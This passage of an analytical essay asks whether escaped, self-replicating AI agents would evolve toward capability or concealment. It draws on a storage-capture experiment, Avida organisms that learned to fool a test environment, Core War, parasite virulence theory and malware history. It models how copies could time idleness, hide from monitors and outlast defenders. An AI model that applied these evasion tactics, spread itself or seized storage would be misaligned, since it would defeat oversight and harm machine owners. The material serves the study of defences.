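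That explanation is plausible but weakly tested, because each method was tried on only one lineage. Terese was already capturing twice as much as Miri at version 5, when all three lineages had followed the same procedure. Katalin's collapse in versions 12 and 13 is also weak evidence of a downward spiral. Both versions trained on the records of versions 8, 10 and 11, so version 13 was close to a repeat of version 12.

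By version 13, the agents in all three lineages had merged or dropped far more strategies than they had invented, and they repeated a few dependable ones. But their skill carried over to Windows-based systems, which were not used in training. On those systems, the last Terese version captured 15.7% of the storage, compared with 3.6% for the original model.

As the agents captured more storage, their first attempts at code failed more often, and in two lineages they eventually failed every time during data collection. Dodgson and colleagues think the agents had learned to fail on purpose, because error messages gave them information and repairs gave them more chances to experiment. The way the training data was built may be a simpler explanation. A run that worked first time left three records, but one that needed repairs could leave up to nine, and every record from a successful run counted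 equally in training. Runs with early failures therefore made up more of the next version's training data, so failing first could spread even if it did nothing to help capture storage.

### Did general ability fall?

Dodgson and colleagues also tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The original model solved 77.6% on a single attempt. At version 13, Terese solved 75.6%, Miri 74.1% and Katalin 74.2%.

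None of the three drops is statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 95% level. The scores correspond to four attempts at each of 164 problems, or 656 attempts in all. If every attempt were independent, a score near 77% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. If all four attempts at a problem always had the same result, there would be only 164 independent observations, and the standard error would be 3.3 points. The standard error of the difference between two scores is therefore between about 2.4 and 4.7 points. Even with the smaller figure, a drop would have to reach about 4.6 points to be significant, and the largest was 3.5.

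Taken together, the three lineages may have declined slightly. Their average score was 77.6% at version 2, the same as the original model's, and 74.6% at version 13, and each lineage scored lower at version 13 than at version 2. Since every model was tested on the same problems, comparing the results problem by problem would be a more sensitive test.

General coding ability did not rise, while the ability to capture storage rose up to fivefold. This fits the quiet prediction's claim about capability, in a task where the agents wrote code all the time. But the agents came to occupy more storage, contrary to the prediction's claim about footprint. Coding scores stayed level partly because the experimenters tried to prevent forgetting by mixing 500 rows of ordinary question-and-answer text into each round of training and starting each round from the original weights.

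The experiment has less to do with survival than its title suggests. The captured space never held a copy of the agent, and a version that captured little still had a successor. The prompt gave the model the goal of freeing space for future backups, so the agents did not have to discover that storage mattered. When they damaged the sandboxes beyond use, the system built new ones. Above all, no owner objected when an agent took over a sixth of the storage. If one had, the large takeovers that filled Terese's training data might have been the first behaviour to disappear.

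Neither this experiment nor the market selected for concealment. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a more natural setting, in which language-model agents gather energy, reproduce, die and leave texts that later agents can use, but the selection pressure there comes from scarce resources and limited lifespans. Adding a hunter to Pilgrim and colleagues' market would take only a small change, such as a monitor that reads the agents' activity and deletes those it flags as suspicious. Comparing that version with one that deletes the same number of agents at random would separate the effects of being hunted from those of high mortality.

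### Mutating the weights at random

In both experiments, the changes to the agents were more directed than random mutation, because Claude rewrote the prompts and training adjusted the adapters. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tried random changes to the weights themselves, using tiny models that could reproduce with little compute.

Each model had 10,761 weights and produced a short program. The environment ran this program, which copied the model's weights, altered a few at random and saved the result as the offspring. The program also contained a table of moves for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, and models with better tables left more offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Scores in the game rose from 50% to between 57% and 60% and then stalled, while the share of models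 that could still reproduce fell. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out. The instructions for copying took up most of the program, so most weight changes that altered the program damaged the model's ability to reproduce.

Twelve populations survived because they stopped mutating. In each, a mutation had turned the instruction that altered the weights into a comment, which a computer ignores. Models with this change copied themselves perfectly, so none of their offspring were defective. They took over, and evolution stopped. These models are much like the locked copies in Harris's theory, except that nobody designed them. Hintze then ran 80 further populations in which perfect copies had a fitness of zero, and all of them died out.

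Models with billions of weights may tolerate small random changes better than these did. But an agent that copies its weights exactly avoids any damage from such changes, so selection would favour it. Its lineage would then evolve through its prompt, code and memory, or through training it carried out itself.

Hintze's other experiments used inherited text. A model produced a program that trained a new model from scratch to produce the same program, and errors in the text served as mutations. In one population, every model had the same computing budget for its own training and its offspring, and there was no other measure of fitness. Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies among a model's offspring rose from 5.5% to 92%. The first mutation to spread made the model slightly larger and increased the computing needed to train it by 19%, but it spread because it made exact copies far more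 common.

When Hintze instead selected for speed alone, a mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population went extinct one generation later.

A lineage selected for copying accurately and with little computation became much simpler. Over several hundred steps, it cut the computation needed for a copy more than 20,000-fold and lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to earlier pieces. It did not need attention because it only had to recite one fixed text. Another lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its fitness, such as the capital of France. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines that held them had changed, and the model answered 84 of the questions about them correctly. Copying errors had slowly degraded the facts, whereas the attention layer disappeared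 because losing it saved computing time.

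## Whether hiding needs intelligence

Under the quiet prediction, survivors will also be hard to find, which neither the arithmetic market nor the storage experiment tested. Whether stealth and low capability go together, as the prediction implies, depends on how an agent hides. It can hide passively by doing less, which takes no intelligence, or actively by anticipating an observer, which might take some.

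### Hiding by doing less

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs. One is about GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it. To prevent runaway computation, the experimenters limited how much processor time a candidate program could use. GenProg then evolved programs that slept forever. These programs never broke the limit, because a sleeping program does no computation, but they didn't repair anything.

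A self-copying lineage can't stay inactive forever, because it has to copy itself sometimes, but the pressure to stay inactive still applies to everything else it does. Suppose a copy needs two minutes of activity a night to stay installed and makes 0.1 new copies a month, and each nightly minute of activity adds 0.01 to its monthly removal rate. A variant spends ten more minutes a night testing and improving its own tools. This adds 0.1 to its removal rate, so the extra work must double its copying rate for the variant to grow as fast as the original. If the gain is smaller, selection favours the copies that don't do the extra work.

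When AIs survive by passive concealment, using an ability puts them at more risk than having it, because owners are unlikely to notice a large model that rarely runs unless they check their disks. Selection for passive concealment alone should therefore stop capability from growing but not eliminate it.

### Playing dead in Avida

Active concealment can evolve in programs with no general intelligence. Charles Ofria, one of the creators of Avida, discovered this by accident while studying how Avida's organisms cope with high mutation rates. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster, and he wanted to separate this benefit from robustness to harmful mutations. He therefore tried to block every mutation that sped up copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the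 mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

Copying rates should never have risen after that. They stayed level at first, but then began to climb. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop copying, so they seemed not to reproduce at all. In their normal environment, they copied faster than their ancestors. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator.

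The organisms' only model of the observer was an inherited association between certain inputs and stopping. That was enough because the inputs reliably distinguished the test from ordinary life. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues more generally that an agent can hide an ability without being more capable than its evaluator overall, as long as it can make the necessary distinctions wherever the evaluator looks. Such behaviour also doesn't require intent, and *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that training could favour concealment in language models in the same way.

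### Observers that are harder to predict

Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as the normal environment's. This helped, but copying rates still rose. The organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and could copy faster afterwards.

Such a gamble can succeed if the survivors copy themselves fast enough. Suppose 100 of these mutants take the test and 50 survive, and that the survivors copy themselves twice in the time an ordinary organism takes to do it once. By the time 100 ordinary organisms would have doubled to 200, the 50 survivors have also reached 200, and from then on they are ahead.

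Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Behaving differently in a separate test no longer helped an organism, because copying faster itself triggered deletion.

Randomness in the test therefore didn't make intelligence necessary, because acting at random worked well enough. Intelligence helps when the observer follows a pattern that a fixed habit can't capture. Suppose a defender inspects every machine on one day of each 30-day month and deletes half the copies that are active that day. In some versions, a notice announces the inspection in different words each time. The table shows the share of copies lost per month.

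| Copy's behaviour | Always the first of the month, with notice | Random day, with notice | Random day, no notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rests on the first of the month | 0% | 48% | 48% |
| Reads notices, understands nine in ten, and rests on those days | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Is active on only ten random days | 17% | 17% | 17% |

When the date never changes, the inherited habit works perfectly and being able to read adds nothing. When the date varies and notices announce it, a copy that can read them loses about a tenth as much as one that relies on the inherited habit. Active concealment favours capability in this case, and some of that capability is probably general, since understanding an unfamiliar notice takes much the same skill as summarising a contract. When there is no notice, being able to read doesn't help. The best protection is then to do less, although the copy gives up two-thirds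 of its activity.

How quickly the pattern changes also matters. If the defender moved a fixed inspection date once every few years, selection could replace one habit with another, but if the signals changed every month, copies would have to learn during their own lifetimes. In Lo and Zhao's simulation, such learning let the population adjust much faster than selection alone did. Arms races with defenders could therefore reward intelligence, but only if there is some sign of the defenders' next move that an agent can interpret.

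### A capable agent that chooses to be idle

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) examines how public information might reveal AI systems that have escaped control. It suggests that early attempts to gain power may leave obvious traces, but that a more capable agent may learn to leave fewer. It also describes a feedback loop in which an agent with more computing resources becomes more capable. An idle agent misses out on this growth, so a capable agent may lose more by staying inactive than a simple script would.

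Idleness can still be worthwhile if the agent times it well. Suppose half of all six-month periods have light monitoring and half have heavy monitoring, in random order. Active copies grow in number at a rate of 0.2 per month under light monitoring and shrink at 0.3 per month under heavy monitoring. Idle copies never reproduce, and owners remove them at a rate of 0.02 per month under either level of monitoring. In the long run, a lineage that is always active shrinks by about 26% per period, and one that is always idle shrinks by about 11%. A lineage that is active under light monitoring and idle under heavy monitoring grows by about 72% per period.

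During a heavy period, this lineage would look exactly like the dormant one. Its footprint would tell defenders nothing about its capability.

Even in this case, selection would favour general intelligence only if the timing were hard to judge. If an agent could recognise heavy monitoring just by counting how many neighbouring copies had vanished, a one-line rule would work as well as a large model and take up far less space.

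### Why parasites don't become harmless

Biologists have faced a similar question about the harm that parasites do. As Bull and Lauring (2014), in *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution*, describe, early theories held that parasites evolve to become harmless, because harming the host is a poor long-term strategy. The equivalent claim about agents would be that their footprint shrinks towards nothing. Roy Anderson and Robert May challenged the idea with a model of how infections spread, in which

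R₀ = *β*/(*μ* + *α* + *γ*)

- R₀ is the average number of new infections that one infected host causes when every other host is susceptible.
- *β* is the rate at which the infected host infects others.
- *μ* is the ordinary death rate of hosts.
- *α* is the extra death rate caused by the infection, which is called its virulence.
- *γ* is the rate at which infected hosts recover.

An infection ends when the host dies or recovers, so it lasts 1/(*μ* + *α* + *γ*) on average. Multiplying this by *β* gives R₀.

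If *α* could change on its own, zero would be best for the parasite. But a parasite that multiplies faster inside its host often spreads more easily and also does more damage. Suppose *β* = 2√*α* and *μ* + *γ* = 0.1 per day. R₀ is then about 1.8 when *α* is 0.01, 3.2 when it is 0.1, and 1.9 when it is 0.9. R₀ peaks when *α* equals *μ* + *γ*, at which point the infection kills half its hosts. A gentler parasite spreads more slowly and gains little in return, because the hosts it spares would soon have recovered or died anyway.

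As in the footprint model, the peak depends on diminishing returns. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* explains that parasites evolve maximum virulence if *β* rises in direct proportion to *α*.

The evidence for these trade-offs is patchier than the theory. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, call experimental demonstrations of them "surprisingly uncommon". Bull and Lauring point out that many common human viruses kill between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of the people who fall ill. So few deaths can hardly limit how fast these viruses spread.

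Kennedy (2023), in *Death is overrated*, proposes that detection, rather than host death, often limits pathogens, because sick people stay at home and healthy people avoid them. Kennedy adds this to the formula by reducing the transmission rate, *β*, by the share of transmission that detection prevents. In a five-day infection that kills almost nobody, a variant that killed 1% of its hosts would need only about 1% more transmission to compensate, while one that kept the average host at home for one of the five days would need 25% more. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, people with flu-like illness cut their daily contacts by 75%. Detection is also the better analogy for agents, since an agent seldom destroys its host computer but may well alert the owner.

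### Myxoma in Australian rabbits

Host death does seem to have limited the myxoma virus, which Australian scientists released in 1950 to control European rabbits. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) reports that the original strain killed up to 99.8% of infected rabbits. Slightly milder strains soon displaced it. They still killed at least 90%, but infected rabbits lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus. For the next 30 years, most strains killed between 70% and 95% of laboratory rabbits.

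The decline stopped well before the virus became harmless because the mildest strains spread badly. In laboratory rabbits without resistance, mosquitoes were most likely to transmit strains that killed 50% to 70% of the rabbits. They rarely transmitted a milder strain, probably because the rabbits' immune systems quickly controlled it. The myxoma trade-off therefore involves recovery as well as death, and *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* notes that researchers originally described it that way.

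The rabbits were evolving too. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, one test strain killed 90% of rabbits at first but only 26% after seven annual epidemics. A strain that had been moderately virulent was now mild, so a virus had to become more virulent to stay infectious for as long.

*Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022) describes the virus's later evolution. Viruses from the 1990s made the immune systems of laboratory rabbits collapse, and some killed faster than the original strain. More recent viruses varied in lethality. Of the first five tested, three killed every rabbit within 13 days, but five of the six rabbits infected with another were still eating and drinking on day 19. Kerr and colleagues suggest that selection favoured viruses that suppress inflammation in the skin, where insects pick them up. The lethal immune collapse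 could then be a by-product of better transmission.

In *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023) found that the rabbits' resistance evolved in steps. It increased quickly for 10 years, stalled for another 10 to 15, and rose sharply again once newly introduced rabbit fleas were also spreading the virus. This change in transmission seems to have caused the second rise.

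### From virulence to footprint

Most of the formula carries over to agents. *β* becomes the rate at which an agent makes new copies, *α* the rate of removal caused by its footprint, and *μ* + *γ* the rate of loss that doesn't depend on footprint. R₀ becomes the number of copies an agent makes before someone removes it. In the footprint model with its original numbers, R₀ is highest at a footprint of 10, but growth is fastest at 16.

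While unused hosts are plentiful, the variant with the highest growth rate spreads fastest. Once hosts run short and the population levels off, the variant with the highest R₀ displaces the others, at least in simple models in which variants don't share hosts. A lineage might therefore evolve a smaller footprint as it runs out of new hosts, even if defenders changed nothing.

The comparison also implies that wiping more machines on a fixed schedule would favor larger footprints, because a copy that will soon disappear anyway gains less from caution. R₀ peaks where the removal due to footprint equals the fixed loss. If owners wiped more machines on schedule, whether or not they had noticed anything, and this raised the fixed loss from 0.5 to 0.6, the best footprint would rise from 10 to 12.

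The analogy between viruses and AI agents fails in several places. A virus must multiply to spread, and multiplying often causes the damage, but an agent might spread faster without a larger footprint by using better code. Bull and Lauring describe the trade-off as a boundary that a parasite first evolves towards and then moves along. Agents may start far from any such boundary, and greater capability could shift it. Defenders can also adapt faster than rabbits, which need generations to become resistant, because a software update can protect millions of machines in a day.

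Agents can also keep backups outside the hosts they run on. Some parasites survive outside their hosts too, and Cressler and colleagues report that most models predict higher virulence when they do, because they depend less on keeping a host alive. By the same reasoning, a lineage with good backups could run more conspicuous copies and survive losing them. The evidence from parasites is mixed, however. Human respiratory parasites that last longer in the environment tend to be deadlier, but a comparison of 16 viruses that infect bacteria found the opposite.

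Most importantly, virulence theory predicts how much harm a parasite does, not what abilities it has. An agent with an intermediate footprint could therefore be clever or crude.

### When deception and ability both pay

In one version of Harris's model of self-designing AIs, a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who allocate computing power. He proves that the population average of each part converges on the highest value that any program in the tree can reach. If programs can combine any level of capability with any level of deception, total fitness is greatest when both are at their maximum, so a population that approaches the greatest total fitness must approach both maximums.

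The proof assumes that fitness has an upper limit, that the locking condition holds, and that the two traits are inherited independently, so that a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing a capable successor. People control reproduction throughout. The model leaves out programs that adapt to what they observe people doing, so deception in the model is an inherited strategy, more like the Avida organisms' response to test inputs than like reading notices.

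The assumption that matters most to the quiet prediction is that capability and deception are independent. Suppose capability can add at most 3 units of fitness and deception at most 2. A program that can have both in full gets 5. But if the two compete for the same memory, a program that splits its memory evenly gets only half of each benefit, and the best program puts everything into capability, for a total of 3. If deception could add 4 units instead of 2, the best program would have all deception and no capability, which is close to the quiet prediction. In the wild, the two benefits might multiply instead of adding, because an agent that owners catch at once gains nothing from its abilities. But if the traits are independent, the product is also greatest when both are at their maximum.

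In this theorem, as in Harris's main theorem, selection favours capability only if capability adds to fitness. For an agent that survives by renewing one login, the first part of the sum might be almost the same for every variant, so concealment would be the only trait under strong selection.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that language-model agents developed stable deceptive strategies as they revised themselves under competitive pressure in a bidding contest. This supports the part of Harris's result about deception, in a setting where agents can respond to rivals.

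Harris suggests that tests with no human judgement might remove the selection for deceiving people, although programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. In Ofria's test, a machine measured copying rates and applied a fixed rule without human judgement, and the organisms still evolved to hide their speed from it.

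## Whether defenders drive capability up

Ofria had to change his test twice before the Avida organisms stopped getting past it. Defenders would presumably treat escaped agents in the same way and tighten their methods whenever copies slipped through. According to the arms-race argument, this would make the agents more capable. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- Defenders never find every copy.
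- The copies they miss differ from the ones they catch, and offspring inherit some of the differences.
- Defenders learn from their misses and change their methods.
- A lineage must therefore keep improving or die out.

The premises are plausible. *From domination to partnership* reports that even in engineered bacteria, where the designers control everything at the start, the best safeguard tested in a laboratory lets about one cell in 100 billion escape. But the word "improving" could mean several things.

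### Antibiotics and computer viruses

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare attempts to control evolving AI to the use of antibiotics. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that an imperfect containment measure is "bound to undermine its own efficiency", because it selects most strongly for ways to evade containment. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds the example of pesticides and recommends that humans have complete control over the reproduction of AI systems.

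The strength of this selection depends on what share of the losses defenders cause. If most copies vanish because people throw away old computers, selection mainly favours copies that move to new ones.

The comparison with bacteria also gives little reason to expect intelligence. *Recognition–decision–execution* describes how bacteria under constant drug exposure repeatedly evolve the same few responses. They pump the drug out, alter the molecule it attacks, repair their membranes better or slow down their metabolism. A bacterium with a new pump is harder to kill but no better at finding food, and one with a slow metabolism survives by doing less, much as agents would under the quiet prediction. Müller and colleagues do predict growing intelligence, but they base this on people's demand for cleverer products.

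Boudry accepts that attempts to stamp out feral AI would breed resistance, but he doubts that the agents would win. He points to computer viruses. A new virus may have an advantage for a while, and some alter their own code to evade antivirus software, but defenders catch up long before every computer is infected. This has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. In his later essay, Boudry adds that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations and that arms races rarely end in permanent victory. He allows one exception, an AI that improves itself too quickly for anyone to respond, but considers it very implausible. Müller and colleagues did not address the virus comparison in their July reply.

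The past few decades may be a poor guide to the pace of the next one. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, also describes 30 years of competition between attackers and defenders, but calls it a treadmill that AI has just sped up. It cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, which found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser.

Even if Boudry is right about who wins, his reply doesn't establish whether capability rises. A stalemate can last whether both sides become much more capable or neither does.

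### What an arms race could produce

Suppose defenders repeatedly delete an agent's relatives, but its lineage survives for 50 generations. The lineage might have gained general ability. For example, its members may now be able to read the documentation of an unfamiliar security program and work out what it detects, a skill with many other uses.

Alternatively, the lineage might have collected specific countermeasures. Its prompt would now contain 40 rules, each for one security program, and its members would be as helpless as their ancestor against any other program.

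A lineage that has adapted to defenders might also have gained no capability. Copies that keep their files in one folder spread until defenders start searching there. Copies that use another folder then take over, until defenders search that one instead and the first kind returns. Biologists call this need to keep changing just to hold one's position the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

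In all three cases an observer would see defenders and agents changing constantly. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would need to save samples of both at regular intervals and test the latest agents against defenders from other times and on unrelated tasks. The table shows how the latest agents should compare with their ancestor.

| What the lineage gained | Against old defenders | Against unfamiliar defenders | On unrelated tasks |
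|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Better | Better | Better |
| Specific counter-measures | Better | No better | No better |
| Nothing lasting | No better on average | No better | No better |

Real lineages could fall between these rows. One might get better at evading every kind of defender but no better at anything else, so success against unfamiliar defenders would not be enough to show that *C(g)* had risen. The length of the inherited text would also help distinguish the cases, since a list of counter-measures grows with each new one unless the lineage drops old entries.

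### Hosts and parasites in Avida

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, came close to running such a test. They used the same nine logic operations in Avida as Lenski and colleagues, but a program could get the resources it needed to reproduce by performing any of them, and harder operations earned no more than easier ones.

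In half of the 100 populations, the programs also had parasites. A parasite could infect a host only if the two performed at least one of the same operations, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. A host could avoid infection by giving up the operation it shared with the parasites and relying on another. If we compare this with an escaped lineage, the hosts correspond to the agents and the parasites to the defenders.

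Avida programs have only one built-in logic instruction, NAND, and must build all other logic operations from it. Zaman and colleagues therefore measured the complexity of an operation by the number of NANDs it requires, from one for the simplest to five for EQU. All populations began with hosts that could perform only one of the simplest operations. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

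Complexity also rose slightly without parasites, a passive trend that arose because no host could be simpler than the first ones. When the experimenters removed the parasites halfway through a run, the hosts ended up much less complex than those that kept their parasites, though still more complex than those that never had any. Most of the gain therefore lasted only if the parasites remained.

Complex operations gave hosts no special protection, since a parasite that could perform EQU could infect a host that performed it as easily as any other host. Parasites pushed hosts toward complex operations by keeping the ability to perform old ones. Individual parasites often performed four or five operations, including some that few hosts still used, so hosts that returned to an old operation could still be infected. To escape, hosts needed an operation that no common parasite performed, and once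 parasites could perform the easy ones, only hard ones were left.

Three further experiments tested this explanation:

- **One mutant at a time:** The experimenters picked a single host that resisted the current parasite, then a single parasite that could infect that host, and so on for 50 rounds. Without populations on either side, the parasites kept little memory of earlier hosts. The hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites.
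- **Frozen parasites:** Hosts faced a varied mixture of parasites, taken from the middle of an earlier run, that never changed. They became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites evolved.
- **Replayed parasites:** Hosts faced parasites that changed exactly as they had in an earlier run, without responding to the present hosts. The result was again in between.

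Varied defenders therefore raised complexity, and defenders that responded to the hosts raised it further. A security company that updates its product on a fixed schedule, without checking what it missed, would be more like the replayed parasites.

Most hosts, however, still performed only one operation at the end, because each extra one would have exposed them to more parasites. The parasites became generalists instead. In the terms used above, the hosts had gained one difficult way to survive, rather than general ability or a list of counter-measures.

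Hosts that had evolved with parasites could also switch operations more easily through mutation. Zaman and colleagues took the most common host from each population and tried every possible change to a single instruction. Changes that replaced one operation with another were more than ten times as common in these hosts as in hosts that had evolved without parasites. The difference was smaller in absolute terms, but remained, when they compared hosts that performed exactly the same operations. An agent lineage might likewise evolve prompts that a small edit could switch from one source of income to another. *C(g)* measures only what the living copies can do, so it would not include this potential in their offspring.

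The result most relevant to language models comes from runs that started with hosts able to perform only EQU. When parasites arrived, these hosts first became simpler, because they had not yet explored the easier operations. Their complexity levelled off once the parasites had caught up, and ended about as high as in the runs that began with simple hosts. An agent built on a language model also starts out highly capable, so its descendants may respond to pursuit by trying every simple hiding place before a clever one.

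Avida's hosts had fewer ways to escape than an agent would. They couldn't hide by doing nothing, because a host that performed no operation could not reproduce. Some of the arms races also ended, although arms races generally continue. The parasites died out in 12 of the 50 runs in which they could evolve.

### Programs that fight in Core War

Core War is a 1984 programming game in which small programs, called warriors, run in the same block of simulated memory and try to make one another crash. Any warrior can overwrite any other, and the last one running wins. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses the game to study what an arms race does to warriors written and modified by a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

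As a baseline, the researchers evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. Between them, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9%. Each had learned little more than how to defeat its own opponent, much like an agent with a rule for one security program.

In the first round of the arms race, the search produced a champion against one opponent. Each later round produced a new champion that had to fight that opponent and all the earlier champions. Kumar and colleagues repeated this from 96 starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that played no part in the evolution. The champions became more general over the rounds, at least as fighters, because the share of human-written warriors they could beat or tie with rose. One evolved warrior reached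 84.5%.

Champions from separate runs also became more alike in which opponents they did well or badly against, although their code stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs.

Turnover depended on memory, as it had in Avida. When each champion had to beat only the previous one, the runs contained many cycles in which warrior A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Requiring champions to beat up to ten predecessors reduced the number of cycles by 77%. Average generality rose over the rounds even with the shortest memory, so some lasting improvement can occur despite frequent turnover.

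This is better evidence for the capability prediction than the Avida hosts provide, but Core War is one game, and its warriors only had to fight. The warriors that did best tended to run many processes while using little memory, which made them hard to kill because an opponent had to stop every process. This defense helps against almost any attacker and requires no understanding of it. In preliminary experiments, larger language models did not write significantly better warriors, so greater intelligence in the writer brought little advantage.

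The designers also supplied much of what made progress possible. They stored every champion permanently, and within each round they kept the best warrior of each behavioural type, even if other types were stronger. The search did markedly worse without this protection for variety, especially in later rounds. Warriors also could not hide from each other, since they all ran in the same memory.

### Five decades of malware

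Malware is the longest real contest of this kind. For *The MalSource Dataset* (2018), Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero collected the source code of 456 malicious programs dating from 1975 to 2016, and found that size and estimated development effort had grown exponentially. They give two inconsistent rates, one of nearly tenfold per decade and the other a doubling every six and a half years, or about threefold per decade. Over four decades, the first would multiply a program's size by nearly 10,000 and the second by about 70. Growth was large at either rate, though some of the late programs were still small.

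The growth in effort is not separate evidence, because the standard formula calculates effort from the number of lines of code, raised to a fixed power. A longer program therefore automatically appears to have taken more work.

A newer and larger collection suggests that the growth in size may have stopped. In *MASCOT*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gathered 6,032 malicious Windows programs from the code-sharing site GitHub, most of them from 2014 onwards. These averaged 5,721 lines, compared with 6,567 in the earlier collection, even though that one went back to the 1970s. Their functions were more intricate, averaging 3.7 independent paths each, up from 2.1. Li and colleagues suggest that malware writers now use compact scripting languages, take ready-made functions from packages and move complicated work to cloud services, so a program can do more with less code of its own. The two collections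 are not strictly comparable, because the older one also drew on underground forums.

We can't tell from these figures how much of the change was due to defenders, because ordinary software also grew and then came to rely on packages and cloud services. To isolate their effect, researchers would have to compare malware that met strong defences with malware that met weak ones.

Some of the code seems to have met very little pressure. Li and colleagues found that other authors were still reusing functions from one 2009 program in 2021. Some had not even renamed the functions, yet more than 70 antivirus engines failed to detect their programs. Selection was evidently not strict enough to remove old faults either. Of the 20 programs that reused the most code from a worm called Mydoom, 13 contained a programming error that occurred in only 7% of the C and C++ programs overall.

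Size and sophistication are also poor predictors of how far a program spreads. The Slammer worm of 2003 was only 376 bytes long and had a faulty method of choosing targets at random, but it infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within about ten minutes. It was small but not quiet, because its traffic overwhelmed parts of the internet. GitHub's collection of malware can't show how size relates to success, because it contains whatever authors chose to publish, including programs that never infected anyone.

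People wrote all of these programs. An author who adds a feature has usually thought about how defenders will respond, and may be paid for the result. The history of malware is therefore evidence of which designs people found worth writing, and only indirect evidence of which ones blind selection would have found. It may also be the authors and their tools that grew more skilled. A self-modifying agent would fall somewhere between human design and blind selection, since it could plan its changes as an author does, but its own survival would depend on them.

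### Escape, retreat or extinction

Defenders can raise a lineage's capability only if some of the lineage survives long enough to change. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* discusses a biological version of this problem, the risk that engineered microbes will mutate and escape a built-in safeguard. The risk depends on the combination of mutation rate and population size. If a single gene controls the safeguard, escape is almost certain in a population large enough to cover a field.

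The footprint model shows what this means for agents. After defenders doubled their vigilance, each copy with a footprint of 4 made 0.8 new copies per month, and owners removed such copies at a rate of 0.9. The population therefore shrinks by one for every eight new copies made, so a population of 1,000 will make about 8,000 more before it dies out. Suppose that one new copy in 10,000 has a change that hides it from the new monitoring and lowers its removal rate to 0.6. By the extinction formula, three out of four such variants still die out. The expected number of successful escapes is then 0.2, which means an 18% chance that at least one variant saves the lineage. The table shows how this chance depends on the number of copies and the speed of removal.

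| Copies at the start | Removal rate of 0.9 | Removal rate of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 22% |

A lineage that declines slowly gets many more attempts to adapt than one that declines quickly. In medicine, antibiotic doses too low to stop susceptible bacteria still select for resistant ones. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) lists this among the lessons of antibiotic resistance for AI. Weak, widespread monitoring might similarly select for agents that resist it.

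The paper also notes that AI agents, unlike bacteria, can reason ahead. If an agent could work out why its relatives were disappearing, and this raised the share of new copies with a working change from one in 10,000 to one in 100, then 100 copies would have the same 86% chance as 10,000 copies that changed at random. This is a strong argument for the capability prediction, because lineages that could reason would survive crises that eliminated the others. But if crises are years apart and maintaining the ability takes a lot of resources, copies without it may take over before the next crisis.

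Agents might also get the solution from other agents. Bacteria pass resistance genes between species on small rings of DNA called plasmids, and *Interactive Alignment* suggests that useful strategies could spread similarly between unrelated agents through text, code or files. One capable lineage could then supply counter-measures to many simple ones, which would not need the ability to invent them.

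Lineages may also survive by moving to less-defended machines instead of improving. Suppose vigilance has doubled on most machines but not on a few forgotten ones. A lineage on the watched machines must raise its yield by about 12% just to stop shrinking, while unimproved copies on the forgotten ones still grow at 0.3 per month. Selection will therefore favour moving to the forgotten machines until they are full. Hosts in Avida similarly switched to simple operations until the parasites could perform them too. If the forgotten machines never fill up or defenders never look there, there is no reason for capability to rise.

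Even a lineage that escapes every control may not last. *From domination to partnership* reports that when researchers released engineered bacteria on a large scale, the bacteria quickly declined or were absorbed into the local community. Other microbes were better at living there.

Defenders' timing could therefore matter as much as how hard they try. If they closed every hiding place at once with two unrelated methods, and a copy needed a separate one-in-10,000 change to evade each, only one new copy in 100 million would have both changes. Even 10,000 copies in slow decline would have about a 0.02% chance of being saved by such a copy. If defenders introduced the methods years apart, the lineage could adapt to one, recover its numbers and then adapt to the other. The defenses would then work like the benchmark Li, Wu and colleagues gave their proof-writing agents, which gets harder as the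 agents improve.

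## Borrowed models, small hardware and the source of new ability

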